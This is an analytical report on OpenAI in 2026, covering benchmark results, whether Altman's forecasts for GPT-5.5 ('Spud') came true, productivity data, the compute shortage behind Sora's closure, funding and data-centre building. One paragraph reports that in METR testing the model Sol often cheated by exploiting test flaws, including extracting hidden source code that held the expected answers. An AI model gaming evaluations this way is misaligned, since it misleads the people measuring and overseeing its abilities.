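FrontierMath Tier 4 changed between GPT-5.5's score of 35.4% and Astra's 97.6%, so the two are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a 12 June update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the revised set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and that is the fair score to compare with Astra's.

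The corrections probably don't explain all of the improvement in GPT-5.5's score. The revised set has 41 private problems. If the model had kept all 17 of its earlier solutions and solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached only 71%. Different test settings or ordinary variation between runs could account for the rest.

Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems. Its lead was smaller elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Sol the same overall score of 61, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, another increase in the cost per token.

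METR tested Sol and got a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) counted those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would have given more than 270 hours, and METR doesn't regard either number as a robust measurement.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether these models share Spud's base. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the training data and reinforcement learning in general terms but doesn't identify the base. Eleven weeks is a short gap for another large pretraining run, so Sol may well be a further development of Spud, though OpenAI could have started a new run earlier. On the longest texts, scores jumped for GPT-5.5, stayed flat for Sol and jumped again for Astra. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 and Astra had new bases and Sol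 didn't, because scores on texts half as long did rise with Sol, from 81.5% to 91.5%.

Astra probably has its own base model. OpenAI credited it to "big bets across pre-training", among other things, and trained it on more chips than any earlier model. *GPT 6* estimates that its pretraining ran from about January to July 2026. If so, OpenAI began work on Spud's replacement before Altman told staff that Spud was ready. When Stratechery asked Brockman whether Astra was a new pretrain, he declined to discuss the model's internal details.

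## Did Altman's predictions come true?

Altman was right that OpenAI would have a very strong model within weeks. He was probably also right that AI was moving faster than many people expected, though that depends on whom he meant. His claim that Spud could "really accelerate the economy" is much harder to test, and by December 2026 the economic data showed no clear sign of it.

### "A few weeks"

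OpenAI released Spud 30 days after the memo, and outside testers had it sooner. Axios reported that some Nvidia employees used the model for several weeks before the launch. The Bank of New York had been testing it "in recent weeks" when its chief information officer spoke to Goldman.

This forecast was easy to make because Altman controlled the timetable and OpenAI had probably started post-training before he wrote. Its accuracy is therefore little help in judging his claim about the economy, which depended on millions of people outside the company.

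### What would count as accelerating the economy?

An economy accelerates when its growth rate rises, though a brief rise doesn't mean much. Output growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour, or labour productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, hours in US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 0.3% and output per hour at 1.4%, so output rose at 1.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A model that helps people do their jobs should mainly affect output per hour.

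When Altman wrote to staff, the latest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March edition of *Productivity and Costs*, showed that output per hour had risen 2.8% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. A fair test of his claim is whether productivity growth rose above that rate and stayed there.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), suggests comparing industries where AI can do much of the work, such as finance and information, with industries where it can do little, such as construction. If productivity growth in the first group rose relative to the second, that could be early evidence of an effect from AI, though the two groups might already have been on different trends.

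Altman's wording makes the claim hard to disprove. "Can" describes what the model is able to do, and he gave no date. Even a large effect from one model would be difficult to see, as a rough calculation shows:

- AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Treat that as 5.7% of working time.
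- Suppose every one of those users switched to Spud, and it cut the time they needed by a further 10%.
- Output per hour would rise once by about 0.057 × 0.10, or 0.6%.

Productivity grew by about 0.35% in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.9% in the third (not annualized). The difference between the two quarters, about 0.55 percentage points, was roughly as large as the hypothetical effect. In reality, many users stayed with Anthropic's or Google's models, and OpenAI replaced Spud as its best model after eleven weeks.

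National accounts also make AI's effect hard to see. When a bank pays for ChatGPT, the subscription is one of the bank's costs, so any benefit appears in banking output and not under AI. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the measure. Past technologies of this kind took years to raise measured productivity because companies had to reorganise before they benefited.

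### What GDPval measures

OpenAI's most relevant evidence was GDPval, its own test of office work from 44 occupations. The model completes a well-specified assignment, and graders compare its work with a professional's work on the same assignment. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

| Model | Wins or ties on GDPval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
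| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These high scores give some support to the word "can", but they don't show much of an advantage for Spud in particular. GPT-5.5 lost to the professional in 15.1% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 17.0%, a reduction of about one loss in nine. Even GPT-5.5 Pro did worse than either standard model, which suggests that a two-point gap doesn't mean much. If a score of 84.9% were enough to accelerate the economy, GPT-5.4 should already have been close to doing so in March.

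The score doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 could do 85% of office work either, and it counts ties as successes. In an ordinary job, somebody has to work out what the assignment is, find the right files and check the result, and an employer doesn't know in advance which 15% of the results will be worse than a professional's. GPT-5.5 scored lower on some of the other office tests OpenAI published, with 60.0% on FinanceAgent and 54.1% on OfficeQA Pro.

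A gain on one task also doesn't always make the whole company more productive. If programmers write code 10% faster but wait just as long for someone to approve it, the company may not deliver anything sooner.

### Experiments at work

The best evidence would come from a controlled experiment comparing the output of workers who have the model with that of similar workers who don't. Soto and colleagues report that such experiments consistently find productivity gains from AI tools, but the studies they cite mostly concern older tools. One of the best known, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, appeared in a journal in 2025 but followed customer-support agents who used a system from the GPT-3 generation. Such research comes out too slowly to test a model that is OpenAI's best for eleven weeks.

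OpenAI offered examples from its own offices instead. Its finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms, totalling 71,637 pages, and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. A sales employee saved 5 to 10 hours a week by automating a report. These gains are plausible, but the company chose the examples, and other things may have changed between the two tax seasons.

Saving time also does not necessarily increase output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, published before the memo, cautions that some data is based on the assumption that workers use all the saved time productively.

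### Productivity after the release

Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The table uses first estimates, which the bureau later revises.

| Quarter | Growth over the year | Growth in the quarter, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
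| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 3.6% |

Yearly productivity growth slowed after the memo. The bureau will probably revise the 2.1% figure up a little, because the government raised its estimate of economic growth later in November, after the bureau published its third-quarter figures on 5 November. That could add 0.2 or 0.3 points, which would still leave yearly productivity growth below 2.8%.

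The figure that most favors Altman is the 3.6% in the right-hand column, from the first full quarter in which customers could use GPT-5.5. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so most of the gain came from other businesses, including the offices where people use AI most. But a single quarter is weak evidence, because quarterly figures can swing widely. US economic growth rose from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second and was back at 0.2% by the fourth, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

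Productivity had already picked up before Spud, and researchers disagree about whether AI was responsible. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a research review on the aleximas newsletter, changed its conclusion in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official data, and now reports signs of AI's effect in the aggregate figures. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity is still small. Their explanation fits the later numbers better, since yearly growth slowed while AI use was spreading. They still think large and lasting gains are likely.

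### Building data centres and using AI

The US economy grew quickly after Spud's release. The government's revised estimate of third-quarter growth was an annual rate of 4.3%, the highest in three years and almost double the previous quarter's 2.2%. Much of this growth came from building AI infrastructure, which weakens the figure as support for Altman's prediction.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment rose at a rate of 12.7% in the first estimate. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at 37.4%. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) called the growth in investment "almost entirely an AI story." Consumers also contributed to economic growth by spending more, partly because of tax cuts and refunds. Baker thinks rising share prices, an indirect effect of the AI boom,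 encouraged them too.

Investment figures overstate what construction adds to the US economy, because many of the chips are imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers, including $80 million on foreign parts. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $80 million of imports, so gross domestic product (GDP) rises by only $20 million. Soto and colleagues found that this subtraction cancelled much of AI's contribution in quarters when imports jumped.

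Data centre construction can also slow the rest of the economy. Baker reports that other construction has been falling since the start of 2025, partly because data centres compete for the same workers. Home building shrank in the third quarter, and prices of computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 13.1%.

None of this requires Spud to be useful. Companies order data centres partly to meet demand they expect, so construction could continue for some time even if the current models did little for their users. Altman was talking about what the model itself could do. Growth from using AI should also survive a slowdown in construction, and that may soon be tested. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, expects AI investment to slow in 2027, according to the Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026).

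### How many companies use AI, and how much

About 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). By December 2026 the share had grown to about a quarter, and it was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Most firms still don't report using AI.

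Other surveys give much higher numbers. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the difference is probably because the Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks, and its sample contains many small firms, which use AI less. In a November 2025 survey of individuals, 41% used generative AI for work, though their employers may not have counted some of that use.

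AI's effect on the economy depends more on how much companies use it than on whether they use it. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had made their companies more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they thought. The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

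McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, similarly found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. A company can benefit from AI without earning higher profits if it passes the savings on to customers, and the survey could have covered only the first few months of GPT-5.5. Still, if AI were already transforming business, one would expect that share to have risen.

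There is no good evidence so far for the strongest version of Altman's claim, that the economy would speed up because people used Spud. The weaker version, that a model like Spud could have this effect once companies learn to use it, may still turn out to be true.

### "Moving faster than many of us expected"

Altman didn't say what "things" were moving faster. He could have meant OpenAI's releases, the abilities of its models or the company's business.

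OpenAI was releasing models quickly. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 came out between December 2025 and early March 2026, about six weeks apart on average. GPT-5.5 followed after seven weeks, GPT-5.6 after eleven and GPT-6 Astra after eight. By November OpenAI had also released an update, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's intervals from April until September were longer than the earlier ones, although Axios had written in April that AI releases were getting faster.

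Release dates are a poor measure of progress because a company can ship one large improvement or several small ones. Brockman acknowledged at the GPT-5.5 launch that people probably had trouble telling so many releases apart.

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and had made his own forecasts, compared people's predictions for the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

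The table gives some of the forecasts he reviewed. The last column shows whether AI had already beaten the forecast when Altman wrote his memo.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened | Before the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Yes |
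| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Yes |
| Length of task a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | No |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | No |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026 | No |

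Todd had been more optimistic than most on the tests in the first two rows, so the typical forecast was even further off. Epoch AI corrected faulty FrontierMath problems in June 2026, which explains some of the later rise in the score, but the score had passed his forecast before then.

Altman therefore had good evidence for his remark in March, and later events strengthened his case. Most strikingly, an AI system appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the motion of fluids, almost three decades before the median researcher expected. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Full validation of the solution could take several years.

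Todd's review is informal, since he chose which forecasts to include and graded his own. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a different survey and reaches a milder conclusion. The survey's median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasts were also close for a test of AI research skills, but too low for computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and much too low for hacking exercises (62% against 82%).

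The two reviews are compatible. Epoch AI looked at forecasts for a single year, while many of Todd's examples were longer-range, which gave small errors time to grow. The forecasters also had different expectations. Respondents to the survey Epoch AI examined expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% by the end of 2025, but Todd was considered unusually optimistic for predicting 32% a year later.

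### Whose expectations?

Altman was writing to OpenAI's staff, so "many of us" probably means them. Nobody outside the company knows what they had expected. If they shared the views of AI company leaders, whose forecasts Todd found slightly too optimistic, they had little reason to be surprised. But OpenAI's researchers are also AI experts, a group that Todd found had underestimated the pace of progress. It is quite believable that many of them were surprised, especially after the jump in coding ability in December 2025.

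If Altman meant people who follow AI in general, the answer depends on how closely they follow it. The public and the superforecasters were badly wrong, while the respondents in Epoch AI's review were often nearly right. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress to AGI, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, progress was 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

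Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and he thinks they were right. Because people who underestimated the models still judged their economic effect fairly well, Altman's remark about speed gives little support to his claim about the economy.

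## Why did OpenAI need more computing capacity, and what did it give up?

In March 2026 OpenAI didn't have enough chips for the products it already sold, and Spud was about to need more. The company closed Sora to free up chips, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. But running the Sora app probably took only a few per cent of OpenAI's capacity. Most of the extra capacity had to come from new data centres, which Altman said he wanted more time to work on.

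### How a lab divides its chips

Large data centres take a year or more to build, so in any month a lab has a fixed stock of chips. It uses some for research, including small experiments and large training runs, and some for inference, which means running finished models for users. It also needs spare capacity for product launches. Heath described the closure of Sora as a trade-off between these three uses.

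Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that the company wouldn't have enough compute even for those. Deciding who got chips was causing more "pain" as the models improved. Axios reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power.

A lab can run short of computing capacity just after finishing its largest training job. The end of pretraining frees a big cluster, but reinforcement learning soon takes up much of it, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts at tasks. Research on the next base model also needs chips. Then the lab has to serve the new model while many customers are still using the old ones, and a better model attracts more use.

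The rule of thumb for pretraining has a counterpart for serving:

serving compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) reported that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or 250 million a second. If the average token went through a model with a hypothetical 100 billion active parameters, the API would need 2 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10⁸ = 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That equals the full output of this report's hypothetical cluster, which took 42 days to pretrain a model, and it doesn't include ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The real load could be lower, because providers store and reuse some of the work on repeated text, or higher, because chips run less efficiently when they generate answers.

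Demand was also growing fast. Codex had over 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier. Brockman said OpenAI makes its models smaller than it could, partly so it can afford to run them.

### Why video costs so much more than text

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and a few hundred tokens are often enough. Sora, a diffusion model, starts with random noise and turns it into a video through repeated passes over the whole clip. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second is 240 images, and the model has to keep every object consistent from one to the next. To do this, it compares each small patch of the video with the others, so doubling the length of a clip can quadruple the computing needed for these comparisons.

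*Why Sora failed*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that a 10-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time and cost $1.30. It also estimates that video takes roughly 100 times as much compute as text. These are outside estimates, but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, in the newsletter The Batch, also reports that each clip took minutes to generate and needed far more processing than text or images.

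Sora also needed its own research. Brockman called it "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, so progress on one did little for the other. OpenAI kept image generation in ChatGPT because it had built that feature on the GPT architecture.

### Sora's short life

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. The standalone app came out at the end of September 2025 and reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week, even though new users needed an invitation. Many people used it to put their own faces into short videos. Others made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., until his estate complained and OpenAI removed his likeness.

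Worldwide downloads of Sora fell from 6.1 million in November to 1.4 million in February, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in The Verge (Field, 2026). The fullest account of what happened inside the company is the Wall Street Journal's *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). It reports that the number of users peaked at about a million and fell below 500,000, and that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day.

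The Information reported that employees had complained that Sora was a drag on computing resources. Jin and Toonkel found that OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard how the company divides its chips between teams, and that some were surprised by how many Sora's team had. Video made little money and didn't improve the language models. The team also shared little of its work with the rest of the company.

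| Part of Sora | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| App and website | OpenAI closed them on 26 April 2026 |
| API | OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date |
| Video in ChatGPT | OpenAI dropped the plan before launch |
| Next video model | OpenAI cancelled the training run shortly before it was due to start |
| Research team | It moved to simulating the physical world, mainly for robotics |

The first two dates come from OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

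### How many chips did the closure free?

OpenAI has never published how many chips Sora used or how many of them went to Spud. The reported costs allow a rough estimate for the app:

- At $1.30 a clip, $1 million a day pays for about 770,000 clips.
- At 40 minutes of chip time each, those clips would keep about 21,000 chips busy around the clock.
- Allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that comes to about 30 megawatts.

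OpenAI put its total 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The app would therefore have used less than 2% of it. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the estimate is based on the app's loss, which is its costs minus its revenue. The estimate also leaves out the research team's chips, which may have been the larger part.

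Forbes's estimate was much higher, at $15 million a day for Sora's videos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). At Sacra's cost per clip, that would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 20 for each of the 500,000 remaining users, though free users could make only about five. The Forbes figure might have been possible at Sora's peak, but it is too high for the number of users Sora had when OpenAI closed it.

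Some reports, including *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud* (Law, 2026), claimed that the chips went towards finishing Spud. According to the Journal, OpenAI needed them for the coding and business products that would run on Spud, and the dates support this. OpenAI closed the Sora app three days after it released GPT-5.5, so most of the chips serving Sora's users couldn't have helped train the model. The cancelled training run could have freed research chips sooner, but nobody has reported where those went.

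### Was compute the real reason?

Altman explained the decision by telling the podcast Mostly Human, "It's always about compute," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He compared it to OpenAI's decision around the time of GPT-3 to shut down projects that were going well, including robotics, and concentrate on language models. Sora's researchers have now gone back to robotics.

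OpenAI may have had other reasons to drop Sora. Fortune's *AI plot twist why did OpenAI kill its Sora video star* (2026) argues that the company probably would not have dropped it so quickly if it had seen a great future for it. A board member of the Render Network Foundation, which lets artists compare video models, told The Verge that Sora was no longer the best at anything. Heath reported that OpenAI had hit "many brick walls" when it sought content deals. The company was also cutting back its range of products before a possible stock-market listing.

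The compute shortage meant that OpenAI had to cut something, and weak use made Sora the obvious choice. Codex also needed a lot of compute, but it was growing quickly and OpenAI gave it more. Sora's financial loss alone probably wouldn't have led OpenAI to cut it. A million dollars a day was about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month, and the company was used to much larger losses.

OpenAI seems to have decided late to close Sora. Simo had praised it in an interview seven weeks earlier, and the company published a post about its safety rules the day before the closure. Jin and Toonkel found that OpenAI had already been looking for ways to pull back, but at first meant to keep selling video through ChatGPT.

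### Disney's abandoned investment

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years and to invest $1 billion in the company. Disney would receive stock warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) instead of a cash licensing fee, according to *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (Bloomberg, 2026). It would also become a major customer, building products on OpenAI's API and giving ChatGPT to its employees. Disney expected to start using a business version of Sora for marketing and special effects as early as the spring.

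Disney never made the investment. Heath called the agreement a "handshake" deal, which may explain why it ended so easily. Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement, though Altman said he had warned Bob Iger, the former chief executive, and his successor, Josh D'Amaro. Both accounts could be true if he told only the two of them. Altman also said the companies were still discussing other ways to work together, but the Journal described the relationship as "effectively dormant".

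The loss was embarrassing but affordable. A week later OpenAI closed a funding round 122 times as large.

### Raising the money

The round closed on 31 March with $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Investors had promised most of it before the memo, since OpenAI had announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the other $12 billion came from a broader group. Individuals investing through banks contributed over $3 billion of that. OpenAI also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

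OpenAI had not yet received all of the committed money. Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with cloud services and chips, so some of their money will probably come back to them as payment.

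OpenAI's $122 billion funding round is small compared with its plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the company's main data centre site, in Abilene, Texas, cost $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of computing equipment. At that price, the round would pay for about four such sites, or 3.2 gigawatts. OpenAI's target for 2030 is 30 gigawatts, which would cost around $1.1 trillion. OpenAI doesn't have to raise all of this itself, because partners such as Oracle buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI, but it has to convince them that it will be able to pay the rent. Arranging this financing would plausibly take up much of a chief executive's time.

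In April OpenAI defended the spending in a note to investors, writing that "compute is now a product constraint". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the note just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, called capacity the main constraint in a memo the same month.

The investor note estimated Anthropic's 2025 computing capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9. If that is right, OpenAI was losing ground in coding tools to a company with about a quarter less compute. Its shortage therefore came partly from trying to do so many things, including serving hundreds of millions of free ChatGPT users. Closing Sora was a sensible response to that problem, and building data centres addressed the rest of the shortage.

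### What OpenAI has built and cancelled

Altman shared responsibility for the buildout with Sachin Katti, formerly Intel's chief technology and AI officer, who had joined OpenAI in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). The "supply chains" in Altman's memo probably included chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, as well as OpenAI's own design with Broadcom. OpenAI was renting capacity from five cloud companies.

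Most of the planned data centres belong to Stargate, a $500 billion project with Oracle and SoftBank. On 29 April, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. That total includes capacity that was not yet running. Six days earlier, Epoch AI had counted seven US sites in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), of which only Abilene was running, at about 0.3 gigawatts. OpenAI trained Spud at Abilene, according to CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story*.

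Abilene has since grown, reaching an estimated 824 megawatts of computing equipment by 1 November, equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. But in March Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2 gigawatts and kept it at 1.2, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, possibly because OpenAI wanted to put newer chips elsewhere.

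Other sites have been slower. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) found no computing equipment running at a second Texas site in July. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* compares Stargate unfavourably with competitors' projects. Stargate's developers chose to build their own power plants because connecting to the grid could take up to seven years in some places. In October the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that power and permit problems had delayed some Stargate sites. Oracle had warned partners that electricity might arrive late in New Mexico, though Oracle was keeping to its schedule.

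OpenAI and Nvidia have backed away from Stargate UK, which has neither confirmed funding nor a grid connection, according to Дорошенко's Ukrainian article *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK*. Leaders of OpenAI's Stargate construction programme left in the spring, and Chris Malone, the head of data centres, left in August as the company moved towards leasing cloud capacity, Compute Forecast reported in *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026). Leasing is quicker than building, but the cloud companies still need sites, power and permission from local people.

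That permission has become harder to get. Days after the midterm elections in November, OpenAI announced a compact with communities near its data centres, which it now calls "compute campuses", and promised to change how it builds them, as Combs reported in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (2026).

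## What was "AGI Deployment"?

AGI Deployment was a new name for Applications, the part of OpenAI that turns models into products and sells them. Fidji Simo, who already ran it, gained no control over research or safety, and the new name was not a formal declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Ten days after the memo, Simo went on medical leave and other executives divided up her work.

### What Simo ran before the change

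Altman announced Simo's appointment on 7 May 2025, earlier than planned, because of a leak. In his message to staff, which OpenAI (2025) published, he described Research, Compute and Applications as the company's three pillars. Applications brought together the existing teams "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Simo would run all of OpenAI's products and business operations.

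Simo had been on OpenAI's board since March 2024. According to Сизов, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and Kevin Weil, then head of product, began reporting to her. Safety Systems kept reporting to Altman, so it was outside her organisation from the start.

### What changed besides the name

As far as anyone has reported, little changed on 24 March except the name and Simo's title. No account mentions a team joining or leaving her organisation that day. Even the closure of Sora mostly affected staff outside her organisation, because the Sora team belonged to the research department. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) cites the team's place there as an example of how confusing OpenAI's structure had become.

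Simo's job had changed more on 19 March, five days before Altman gave her the grander title. OpenAI confirmed that day that it would combine its main products in one desktop app. Greg Brockman would temporarily oversee the overhaul, and Simo would lead the sales team as the company prepared to market the app, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans desktop 'superapp' to streamline user experience* (2026). She had already handed over some of the product work by the time she received the new title.

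In July, Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) gave a reason for the new title, without attributing it to anyone. The title was meant to reflect a shift in which executives concentrated on robotics and building AGI while moving more of OpenAI's capabilities into a single app. This explanation is only half convincing, because Simo was responsible for the app but not for research on robotics and AGI.

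### The superapp and the "side quests"

Judging by the dates in Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, Simo set out the new strategy at a company-wide meeting in the second week of March. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told employees. In 2025 OpenAI had launched or announced Sora, the Atlas browser, shopping features in ChatGPT and a hardware device designed with Jony Ive. Altman had compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that the approach had left the company without focus, and that managers often moved computing capacity between teams at short notice.

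Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". As The Decoder explains, Anthropic had made fewer bets and already sold its chatbot, its coding agent and an agent for office work in one desktop app. OpenAI planned to join three products of its own:

- ChatGPT would supply the conversation and most of the users.
- Codex would do the work. An agent that can write and run programs can also sort files, analyse a spreadsheet or put together a report.
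- Atlas would let the agent use websites.

The Decoder suggested in March that Spud might be the model behind the super app. Heath (2026) reported in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* that Codex would be the foundation of the app itself. Codex's product lead, Alexander Embiricos, told Heath that he wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT without making people choose between "modes". OpenAI had good reason to worry about modes. In 2025 it had given ChatGPT an agent mode that could operate a browser, and most of its users reportedly gave up on it because they didn't know what it was for.

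Two days before the memo, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote that nobody yet knew what the right user experience was, or what advantage OpenAI had over its competitors. He saw the side projects as experiments aimed at finding something more durable than "a commodity model". If he was right, OpenAI risked ending that search before it had found anything.

Codex's rapid growth is the best answer to Evans, but Codex still had far fewer users than ChatGPT, and The Decoder thought that tasks other than coding probably made up a low single-digit percentage of its use. OpenAI was betting on a kind of work that few of its customers were doing yet. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Heath in late March that within six months AI would change all knowledge work as it had changed engineering. The productivity figures for the third quarter don't show a change that large.

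### What OpenAI means by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is demanding, because the systems must work largely on their own and do better than people, not just as well, at most paid work. The charter includes no test for whether a system meets this standard. Even GPT-5.5's high score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, wouldn't establish whether the model qualifies.

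OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, used a different definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it through OpenAI's public statements and press reports. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because profit also depends on popularity and competition, a product could earn that much without outperforming anyone, or outperform nearly everyone and earn far less because competitors kept its price low.

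At first, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely to escape its obligations (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. On 27 February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the verification process were unchanged, but they didn't publish the definition. Those terms were in force when Altman wrote his memo, and the companies replaced them five weeks later. The table compares the announcements by OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

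| Subject | Terms on 24 March 2026 | Terms announced on 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
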